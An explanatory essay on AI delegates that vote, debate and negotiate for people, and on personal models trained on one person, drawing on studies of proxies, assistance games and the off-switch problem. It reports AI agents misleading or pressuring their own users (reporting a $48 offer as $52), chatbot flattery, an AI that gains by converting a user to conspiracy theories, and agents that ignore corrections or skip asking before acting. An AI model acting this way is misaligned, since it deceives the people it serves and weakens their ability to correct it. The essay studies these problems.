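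Even so, a fallible delegate may be better than none. When the fund company Vanguard offered some of its investors a choice of voting policies, only 2% took part. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI representative that learns from their background and their answers to open-ended questions, votes for them, and notifies them of each vote and the reasons for it so that they can correct it. The fund would weight each predicted vote by the size of the investment, and could either round it to a yes or no or keep it as a probability. If the model gives each of 1,000 investors with equal holdings a 60% chance of supporting a proposal, rounding produces unanimous support, while averaging the probabilities produces 60% support.

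Fulay and colleagues suggest that AI representatives might eventually vote as investors would if they had time to study each proposal. Political theorists distinguish a delegate in the strict sense, who votes as the people he represents would, from a trustee, who uses his own judgement about what is best for them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles using 100 fictional American voters. Several language models predicted each voter's choice when acting as delegates, and estimated how each outcome would affect the voter's welfare over time when acting as trustees. When the trustees gave heavy weight to the long term, average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and support for more immigration from 59% to 92%.

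The first change brought the votes closer to expert opinion. On immigration, where experts have no such consensus, the votes moved towards the models' default position, the one they took when they had no voter to represent. On every topic where experts agreed, the models' default matched the experts' position, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees reasoned about voters' interests or simply voted for their defaults. It therefore doesn't justify calling the first change better judgement and the second bias.

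### Predicting an electorate

César Hidalgo proposed in 2018 that citizens could have software agents that help them take part in many more decisions, an idea he called augmented democracy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes a test of the idea by Gudiño-Rosero, Hidalgo and Umberto Grandi. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 people chose between pairs of policies from a set of 67, such as curbing tax evasion and privatising state-owned companies. Each person made about 33 choices on average.

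The researchers fine-tuned six older language models on the choices of half the participants. The models then predicted the other half's choices from facts such as their age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 76.7% of the time. It had no data on these people's own choices, so it was matching them to similar people rather than learning what was peculiar to each. Still, the models usually predicted better than a rule which assumes that people always choose policies from their own side's programme. Some models gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies, which is more worrying for a delegate.

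The predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The researchers measured each policy's popularity by how often people chose it over another. The choices of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in popularity across the full group. Adding predicted choices for about a fifth of the remaining people raised this to about 75%. With a sample of 25%, adding predictions raised it by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

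Averages can be accurate when individual mistakes cancel out. Suppose 50 of 100 nurses favour a new rota, and a model is wrong about 16 of the nurses. If it counts eight supporters as opponents and eight opponents as supporters, it gets the total right. If all 16 mistakes go the same way, it predicts a vote of 66 to 34.

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) found many mistakes of the second kind. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 short profiles of 5,141 Americans who had voted in the 2020 presidential election. It predicted about 85% of their votes correctly, and its estimate of the overall Democratic share was only 3 points off. But it underestimated that share by 10.6 points among men and by 10.8 points among people who had not studied beyond high school. It also exaggerated the difference between men and women more than threefold.

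Attempts to correct such errors often failed. Asking the model five times changed almost nothing, because it nearly always repeated its answer. When Qi and colleagues told it not to under-represent racial communities, its error for Native American voters, a group of only 89, rose from about 12 to 26 points. Leaving gender out of the profiles reduced the largest gender error by 42%, but leaving out race made the model underestimate the Democratic share among Black voters by 18.5 points. The profiles contained only a few facts about each person, so delegates that had interviewed their owners might make fewer such errors.

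### Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents interview people and then debate on their behalf (Low, Duys and colleagues, *Habermolt*, 2026). Each agent records what it learns about its user in a text document called its memory. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open debates and joins those where it judges it knows enough to represent her. It writes an opinion for her, ranks statements the group might agree on, and may propose one itself. The user may not know about the debate, but she can later edit or withdraw anything the agent wrote, and the platform then recalculates the result.

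The agents often faced questions that their users had not discussed with them. Opinions they wrote from memory alone had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic (identical texts score 1). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own views filled the gaps in what the agents knew about their users. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete such an interview may hold more distinctive views anyway.

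An interview can also influence the views it records. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, an article about the project by Low and Duys, gives the example of a parent discussing a social media ban for under-15s. She leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried she is about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent then presents whichever answer it received as her opinion in the debate.

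### Selling a bicycle

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. Claude agents then negotiated with one another on behalf of the employees, whom they could not consult. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. One man's agent judged his taste so accurately that it bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which he probably didn't need.

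The researchers also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of the four runs, they randomly assigned some people Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others the weaker Haiku 4.5. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. On average, Opus sold items for $2.68 more and bought them for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12.

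The employees then ranked their bundles of purchases and sales from each run, which measured success by their own valuations. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Someone who gets $38 for a broken bicycle doesn't know that another agent would have got $65, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way to find out whether a delegate bargains well.

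People who told their agents to bargain aggressively did no better than others after the researchers adjusted for their higher asking prices. Instructions may matter more in other markets. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which results varied more when people wrote prompts for their negotiating agents than when they negotiated for themselves.

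### The argument over political proxies

Supporters of AI proxies point out that people already delegate most of their decisions. Voters rely on parties, investors on fund managers, and home buyers on brokers, usually without giving them detailed instructions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an extract from a book by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, argues that representatives learn very little from elections about what each voter wants. A party also offers its policies as a bundle, so a voter may have to vote for a transport policy she dislikes to get the health policy she wants. A personal proxy could consider each policy separately, and could read the last page of a long ballot as carefully as the first. On this view, a proxy should be compared with the delegates people have now, or with not voting at all, rather than with a citizen who studies every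 question.

Critics can accept that comparison and still object that proxies misrepresent some groups more than others. A party may also represent some of its voters badly, but they can read its published programme and reject it. If the proxies for less educated men all lean too far to one side, those men may have no way of noticing. Proxies could also concentrate power. Hall imagines three AI systems controlling 80% of shareholder votes, so that anyone who wanted to win a vote would study three models instead of persuading millions of investors.

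Critics also worry about what people lose by not taking part. Schneier and Sanders, who are broadly hopeful about the technology, warn that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than simply having them ready for an AI to discover. Suppose the hospital proposes cameras on Ruth's ward, and her proxy votes against them because she values patients' privacy. Had she gone to the meeting, she might have heard about an assault that a camera would have recorded, and changed her mind. The proxy correctly predicted how she would vote if she missed the meeting, but it gave her a reason not to go. Gudiño-Rosero calls the long-term version of this risk political deskilling, in which people who trust their agents lose interest in understanding what they are voting for.

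Supporters can reply that a proxy might help its owner form a view. One of Hall's students asked his delegate what it had assumed about him. It answered that he wanted companies to be transparent but didn't want to restrict them. He agreed, but had never put this into words. Yet his instructors noticed that they sometimes seemed to be letting Claude think for them on issues where they were unsure.

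The objection is weaker for votes people would otherwise skip. Investors who ignore a hundred shareholder proposals usually haven't thought about them, so a proxy that voted on them would displace very little thought. The objection is stronger for a staff council or a local referendum, where people might otherwise talk to each other. Ruth may also want to cast some votes herself, even if her proxy would vote the same way, because she wants to take responsibility for the result.

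### Confirmation, abstention, revocation and audit

The simplest safeguard is for the delegate to ask its owner before acting. Many people want this, though it may reduce their gains. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. In different games, they had access to an AI adviser that suggested moves, an AI that commented on their plans, or an AI delegate that acted for them with no veto. Groups gained most when they had access to the delegate, although the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 19% of participants said they would choose the delegate for another game, while 44% would choose the adviser. Participants often changed or ignored the adviser's good suggestions.

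But the researchers had assigned each person a value for every colour of chip, so the AI could not misunderstand what anyone liked. Preventing such misunderstandings is one of the main reasons to let people confirm a decision. For example, one man could have used a veto to avoid buying a second snowboard.

Confirmation also depends on the agent describing the deal honestly. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested eight models in seven bargaining games, with another model playing the user. Agents whose users took an active part earned 13.7% more on average, while users who left everything to the agent gained nothing. However, in 14.3% of games, agents misled or pressured their own users, for example by reporting an offer of $48 as $52. A user who sees only the agent's summary might approve a deal that nobody has offered. Software could reduce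 this risk by also showing the original offer.

If confirming everything takes too long, a delegate could abstain or ask its owner only when it is unsure, as Schneier and Sanders suggest. This works only if the delegate can tell when it is likely to be wrong. In Qi and colleagues' test, Claude was wrong about 15% of voters but gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of them. Abstaining whenever its answers varied would have prevented almost none of its mistakes.

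Abstaining has drawbacks too, since the result then depends on whoever does vote, but delegation can be worse. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) simulates a vote on local projects in which the less expert half of the voters either abstain or give their votes to other people. When they all used personal delegates, the outcome was 3% less accurate than when they abstained. The delegates were older and gave few points to projects such as a free clothes exchange.

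Revocation lets an owner withdraw a delegate's authority or correct what it has done. On Habermolt, only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform had ever revised an opinion. The other agents may have been accurate, but it is equally possible that nobody checked. The platform therefore sends each user a weekly email highlighting the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Correcting an agent's memory doesn't change the opinions it has already submitted elsewhere, so a busier agent leaves more to correct. Ruth can withdraw an opinion from a website, but she can't take back a vote after it has been counted or a bicycle after someone has taken it home. For actions that can't be undone, Zhu and colleagues suggest a veto window, a short period in which the user can stop the delegate's decision before it takes effect.

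An audit tests the delegate before it gets any power by comparing its choices with decisions the person made but the delegate has not seen. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* argues that people need such evidence before they let an agent negotiate for them. In the framework's own test, models predict how a group's answers to a new question will be distributed. This can show whether a model represents some groups worse than others, but it provides little evidence of whether Ruth's delegate represents her.

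Hall's class tested individuals, but ten votes are too few to certify anyone's delegate. A delegate that is right only 60% of the time will get at least eight out of ten votes right about one time in six. The test should also include the things that make delegation harder than prediction, such as unfamiliar subjects, offers to trade one vote for another, and the same proposal in several wordings. Hall wants AI companies to warn users when a small change of wording would reverse a recommendation.

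An owner could continue the audit after the delegate starts work. Each year, Ruth might pick a few real votes at random, cast them herself before seeing what the delegate would have done, and then compare. If they disagreed more and more often, she would know that the delegate had fallen behind her views. She would also have to think about at least those few questions herself.

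## A complete personal model: imitation, idealised advice and changing values

A delegate that votes on shareholder proposals or sells a bicycle needs little information about its owner. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern Branwen (2026) instead proposes a language model that would learn from everything a person writes, screen her messages before she reads them, and do most of her work as she would have done it. The proposal is partly defensive. Branwen's great-aunt no longer trusted herself to recognise phone scams and let her daughter screen all her calls, and Branwen expects everyone else to need similar help within a few years.

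### Training on one person

An ordinary chatbot's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it. If Ruth spends an hour correcting a chatbot, her corrections last only as long as they stay in its prompt or a file of notes. A guardian angel's weights would keep changing as she used it. Its developers would start with a model trained on very varied text, preferably one that hasn't been turned into a polite general assistant, since Branwen finds that such assistants imitate individuals badly. They would train it on Ruth's emails, chats and notes. They would then keep training it on each new message and correction as it arrived, an old technique called dynamic evaluation. Branwen estimates that this costs over three times as much as running a model with fixed weights, and advises designers to plan for more than $1,000 a month per user.

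The system would also ask questions, which it could choose by training several slightly different copies of the model and seeing where their predictions disagree. If every copy predicts Ruth would decline an invitation, the system declines it. If half of them predict she would accept, it asks her and trains on her answer. Branwen thinks a model can learn far more from the right questions than from recordings of daily life, because most days are predictable and people rarely face the unusual choices that would show what they care about. Eventually, the user should have to answer only a few hard questions a day.

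Branwen has not yet tried this, but plans to start with about a gigabyte of personal writing, including more than a million chat messages. The result would count as promising if the model, given a one-sentence topic, wrote an essay that Branwen could publish without embarrassment or heavy revision.

### Sharing a person's goals by definition

According to Branwen, people could trust such a model because "it is, by definition, allied with its principal" (the person it acts for). Branwen holds that a person consists of their personality, values and preferences, not their memories or body, so a model that captured all three would deserve the trust that person has in themselves.

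A perfect copy of Ruth's values has Ruth's values by definition, but this doesn't show whether a particular model is such a copy. Training makes the model better at predicting what Ruth will write and decide. But in Shah and colleagues' mazes, the model that predicted behaviour best was almost useless for finding out what the simulated agents wanted.

A copy could also attach the right values to the wrong individual. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot can learn from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, but they don't want the robot to want coffee for itself. Similarly, a model that exactly copied Ruth's wish to have her daughter confide in her would try to get the daughter to confide in the model. Ruth needs a model that pursues her goals on her behalf rather than one that resembles her.

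Ruth will also keep changing after the model has learned about her. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that an emulation would have to keep studying the original person just to keep understanding her goals, and that under most conditions it would eventually stop being aligned with her. Branwen answers that the drift only has to be slow enough not to matter within one lifetime, and that the model can always ask her.

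### What the guarantees assume

Branwen also appeals to mathematical guarantees from imitation learning, particularly for a method called DAgger. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of Ruth at the wheel, then drifts slightly towards the kerb. Ruth never drove there, so the recordings don't show how to get back, and one mistake leads to another. With DAgger, the program drives, Ruth says what she would have done in the situations it gets into, and it trains on her answers. If the program only copies recordings, its total error can grow with the square of the length of the drive. With DAgger, the total error grows only in proportion to the length, provided that single mistakes are easy to recover from.

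These guarantees limit regret in a narrower sense than elsewhere in the study of reward functions, because they compare the program only with the best imitation that a model of its kind could achieve. A comment in the source file of *Guardian Angels*, quoting Claude, adds that the guarantees assume the model can represent the person at all. If no setting of the weights reproduces how Ruth weighs sleep against duty, the guarantee covers only the closest approximation the model can make.

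The guarantees also treat the teacher's answers as correct. Branwen calls the user an "oracle" who defines the reward function. A program that accepted exactly the shifts Ruth accepts would have no regret by this measure, however many of them were bad for her. The guarantees therefore help protect against inaccurate imitation, but not against a program that accurately copies the teacher's mistakes.

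Biddulph (2026), in *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI*, says that an AI that does whatever a certain human would do is in some sense "trivially aligned to that human". The argument assumes a simulator that can faithfully reproduce anyone doing any mental task, faster and more cheaply than the person, and in many copies at once. Biddulph thinks such simulators would be enough to transform society, and might be significantly safer than the AI systems we are otherwise likely to get. But they could still be very harmful and destabilising, so Biddulph wants a careful public discussion of how to deploy them.

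The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested fall far short of this assumption, but it lets us set prediction errors aside and examine the problems that remain. A faithful simulator of a swindler will swindle people, and one of Ruth will agree to almost anything her manager asks. A thousand copies of Ruth's simulator could agree to a thousand requests in a morning.

### Imitating or maximising

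Branwen also wants more than imitation. He thinks a guardian angel should produce what its user would have produced, "but with higher quality". For an essay, this might mean checking more references than the writer had patience for, and the writer can read the result and judge it. A higher-quality answer to the ward manager is less clearly defined. If the model refuses a shift that Ruth would have accepted, someone has to decide whether the refusal is an improvement or an error, and her past answers to the manager can't show which it is.

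The alternative is to infer what Ruth values, score every available option, and choose the highest. This no longer copies her slips, but one wrong score can lead to a very bad choice. Suppose a model scores 1,000 ways of arranging Ruth's next year. It scores 999 of them exactly right, and the best of these is worth 9. The remaining option is a contract for permanent nights with a large bonus. The model has learned that Ruth likes extra money and helping the ward, and she has never had such an offer, so it scores the contract +10 and chooses it. The contract is actually worth −100.

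The model's average error is 110 ÷ 1,000 = 0.11 points, which looks excellent. A tester who checked 200 of the 1,000 options at random would have an 80% chance of finding no error. But a program that picks the top score will always choose the contract, and its regret is 9 − (−100) = 109.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues studied this gap in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) and proved that a low enough average error guarantees low regret. However, for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data sets on which a model can achieve that error and still lead to high regret. This happens because a program that searches for high scores moves away from the situations the data came from. Ruth's data contain hundreds of ordinary calls about single shifts and nothing like the contract.

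The harm depends on how many options the program examines. Suppose the other 999 options have values spread evenly from 0 to 9, and the program examines a random sample of the 1,000 and chooses the one with the highest score.

| Options considered | Chance that they include the contract | Average value of the choice to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.4 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 7.1 |
| 50 | 5% | 3.4 |
| 100 | 10% | −2.0 |
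| 1,000 | 100% | −100 |

Searching helps her at first, but too much of it does harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and Griffin, 2023) reports the same pattern in a wide range of simulated environments, where optimising an imperfect measure often improved the true result up to a point and then made it worse. The paper proposes a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the decline. However, stopping early gives up some of the benefit, and in the table it requires a good idea of how bad the worst mistake might be.

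Small random errors are less dangerous to Ruth than a rare, enormous error about something she has never done. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a simple case in which each score is the true value plus independent noise. If true values and noise vary equally, an option that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better, because half of its lead is luck. Ruth would be disappointed, but higher-scoring options would still be better on average. In the 2022 experiments, true quality sometimes fell as scores rose, so this kind of noise couldn't have been the only problem. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) calls this effect of noise the most fundamental and unavoidable problem.

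A compromise is to let the program search but penalise it for straying too far from what Ruth usually does. Companies use a similar penalty when they train chatbots on human ratings. Fluri and colleagues show that large regret remains possible with such penalties. A strong penalty also brings back the original difficulty, because a program that stays closer to Ruth's habits keeps more of her mistakes.

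### Assistance games

A program designed to allow for errors in its scores could ask before signing the contract. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this idea as a problem now often called an assistance game. A human and a robot both earn points according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows the function at the start. Both therefore gain when the human helps the robot learn it.

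In the paper's main example, a woman first makes two office supplies, either two of a kind or one of each. A robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Say a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If she thought only about her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, they are worth only 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 points to gain 4.1. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning rules this out, because it assumes that people under observation behave as if nobody were watching. In simulations with 500 random reward functions, the robot's regret was lower after demonstrations chosen to teach than after demonstrations that simply scored highest.

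*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies similar reasoning to whether a robot will let a person stop it. Suppose Ruth's assistant assigns a 60% chance to tonight's shift being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Accepting without asking gives an average result of 2, and refusing gives 0. If the assistant lets Ruth decide, and she always knows which case is real, she accepts the shift only if it is good for her, and the average is 6. The assistant therefore has a reason to leave the decision to her, even without a rule telling it to obey.

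The argument holds only if the assistant is uncertain and the person is reasonably rational. If Ruth decides wrongly 30% of the time, asking her is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is still more than the 2 from acting without asking. At 40% the two are equal, and beyond that the assistant does better by ignoring her. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that the original calculation relied on unrealistic assumptions. They worked out the robot's best action for any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, but someone still has to supply the right pattern.

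An assistant that is confidently wrong will calculate that asking is worth little. Suppose it puts the chance of a disastrous error about the night contract at 1 in 1,000. Asking would save Ruth 109 points in that case, so it is worth about 0.11 points on average. If an interruption lowers her score by 0.2 points, the assistant signs without asking. A guardian angel's several copies may not help, because they have all learned from the same ordinary calls. They could all give the contract a high score, and the system would treat their agreement as a sign that it didn't need to ask.

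Faults in the program can be worse. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines agents whose programmers made a mistake, such as reversing a sign in how the agent represents the reward function. Such an agent can ignore a human's corrections, and in some cases nothing the human does will lead to a good result. Designers can add a check that compares the agent's predictions with what people actually tell it to do, but this guards against only some kinds of fault.

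The most serious assumption for a personal model is that the person knows her own reward function. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed the requirement that she act rationally but still assumed that she fully knows what she wants. Ruth may never have compared longer café hours with a limit on night shifts. If her assistant asks, she will give an answer, but the question may have created the preference that the assistant records.

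Ruth may also give different answers at different times. She says no if the assistant asks on Sunday afternoon whether she wants more nights this month, but yes if it asks while the manager is on the phone. She is sincere both times. An assistant that can choose when to ask can largely choose the answer, so it needs another reason to prefer one answer to the other.

### Advice from an idealised self

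One possible reason is that one of the two is better informed. Ideal-advisor theories rely on this idea, since they hold that what is good for Ruth is what a fully informed Ruth would want for her actual self. The philosopher Peter Railton, who proposed such a theory in 1986, gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

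The ideal Lonnie is an adviser, and he doesn't want clear fluids himself because he isn't ill. Treating the ideal self as an adviser makes the theory more plausible than one on which people should do what their ideal selves would do. A perfectly self-controlled Ruth could keep doughnuts in the house, but she would not advise the actual Ruth to.

A proxy model for Lonnie would only have to correct one belief about milk, but an adviser on how to live would have to know what each possible life is like. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could know this. Someone who already knows many other lives can't experience what it is like to be an Amish person who has never heard of the alternatives. Sobel considered giving the adviser amnesia between lives and then restoring all the memories at once, but it is hard to see why a person in that condition would compare the lives sensibly. He also pointed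 out that an adviser so superior to the actual person might regard her life as we might regard life after severe brain damage, and think she would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati added in 1995 that what a person can appreciate depends on her character. A timid man would have to stop being timid to feel the appeal of a reckless life from the inside. An adviser who could appreciate every life open to Ruth might therefore have none of her character, and it would be unclear why the actual Ruth should care what the adviser recommends. The Margo dispute raises a similar doubt about an imagined patient who regains her capacity for an hour.

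These objections to the theory are strongest when the adviser has to know everything, and much weaker if a model corrects one belief at a time. When Ruth's assistant discovers that an agency nurse can cover the ward, it can predict that Ruth would stay at home if she knew this. The idealisation is then an ordinary prediction, which the assistant can check by telling her and seeing what she does.

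Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a related distinction in 2004, when he proposed coherent extrapolated volition as the goal of a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed. The proposal covers all of humanity but starts with individuals. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it holds the diamond. The diamond is in box B, so someone who wants to help Fred gives him box B.

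Yudkowsky used "distance" for the gap between a person's present wishes and her extrapolated ones. The distance is short if she would agree as soon as somebody explained the facts, as Fred would, and long if she would find the conclusion alien even after a patient explanation. He used "spread" for cases in which the extrapolation could come out in several different ways. Suppose a model predicted that fifty years of reflection would lead Ruth to leave her family and join a convent. The distance would be long, and there would also be spread, because a slightly different order of books and conversations might have led her to politics instead. It would be absurd for an assistant to act on that prediction now.

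It is sensible to keep a personal model close to the person's current values, but this doesn't remove the need to choose. Some of the convictions people later hold most firmly were once far from what they believed. A guardian angel limited to small corrections would have helped a slave owner become better organised without persuading him to give up slavery.

### Experiences that change a person

Both the ideal adviser and the simulator start from Ruth as she is. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses choices that change the person who makes them. Her best-known example is having a first child. Someone who has never had one can't know what it will be like for her, and the experience may also change what she cares about. Paul compares it to an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say it is wonderful and you can't understand until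 you try it, but becoming vampires may have changed what they value.

If Ruth had had a guardian angel at twenty-eight, before her daughter was born, it might have learned that she loved travel, silence and sleeping late, and predicted that she would dislike being a mother. A second model, trained on the lives of many similar women, might have predicted that she would be glad afterwards. Both predictions could be right. Data about many other people can answer part of Paul's worry, because it is evidence of how satisfied Ruth would be. But it doesn't settle whether she should act on the preferences she has now or those she would have as a mother. Paul suggests that people in this position can instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become. A model could put that question to Ruth, but she would still be answering it with her present preferences.

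### Models that change the people they serve

A child changes Ruth without aiming to, but a program trained to please her may have an incentive to change her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her. Alice ends up eating badly and truly satisfied with her assistant, an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

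Carroll and colleagues extend the usual mathematics by letting the reward function change over time, partly in response to what the AI does. In their simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes being shown them at first, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later showing scores +100. If the AI scores each showing by Bob's values at the time, the total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and +100 after three. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally, for a simple class of such problems, that if changing a person's reward function makes their long-run average reward higher than it could ever be without the change, an AI that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause that change.

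Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives and creates others. A program that optimises only for the next click will choose clickbait, even though this later makes the user trust and enjoy the recommendations less. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
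|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI may gain by making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Her early views may become locked in |
| The person as she would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help her develop any better than that |
| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
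| The person now, with no thought for the future | Clickbait is still possible |
| One privileged version of her, such as an idealised self | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version of her, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Judging an AI's help by the values a person ends up with is like training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its answers. The chatbot can raise those ratings by flattery, as GPT-4o did. Judging by the values the person started with fails in an example adapted from Parfit, though it seems safer. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition urges him on until he becomes one. He then hates it, but the AI keeps him writing because he used to want to be a poet.

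Almost everyone sides with the original Bob, but the same numbers could describe a boy who hates piano lessons and grows into a man who is grateful for them. Carroll and colleagues note that a change of story can make the same influence look desirable, so the mathematics may not determine the right answer. This problem resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but it remains even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows what every version of the person wants and how she will change.

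They are still cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends and children whose values are changing. But friends have limits that a guardian angel would not. Ruth's sister sees her once a week, while a guardian angel would read all of Ruth's messages before she did, decide which ones were worth her attention and choose the questions she answered.

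*Guardian Angels* sets rules against abusing this position. The model must not steer its user in any way that "does not derive from the principal themselves", and it should help her develop her ideals rather than settle for the ones she has. The two rules conflict when she has not yet formed the ideal. If Ruth's model predicts that she would come to love teaching, and so shows her an article about nurses who retrain as teachers, it is hard to say whether the resulting ambition to teach derives from Ruth.

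Imitation has an advantage over maximisation here, because a model trained only to predict Ruth isn't rewarded for making her happier with its decisions. This avoids the incentive that leads to Bob's conversion, but influence can still build up by accident. Suppose the model drafts a reply slightly more agreeable than Ruth would have written, and she sends it because she is tired. The model then trains on that reply as an example of how she writes, and its next draft is a little more agreeable again. Meanwhile, Ruth reads the warm responses to these messages and may start to think of herself as an agreeable person. The predictions would stay accurate throughout, because the model and Ruth would be changing together.

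Carroll and colleagues warn that regular retraining may not undo a change like this, since a person whose preferences have shifted will express the new ones. Their definition of influence compares Ruth with the person she would have been without the AI, and after ten years nobody could observe that person. Branwen proposes keeping a permanent log of everything the user tells the model, mainly for security and retraining. Ruth could also use it to see what she said about night shifts, her sister and her work before the model arrived. If her answers had changed a lot, she could ask why, though she would be judging the change by her changed values.
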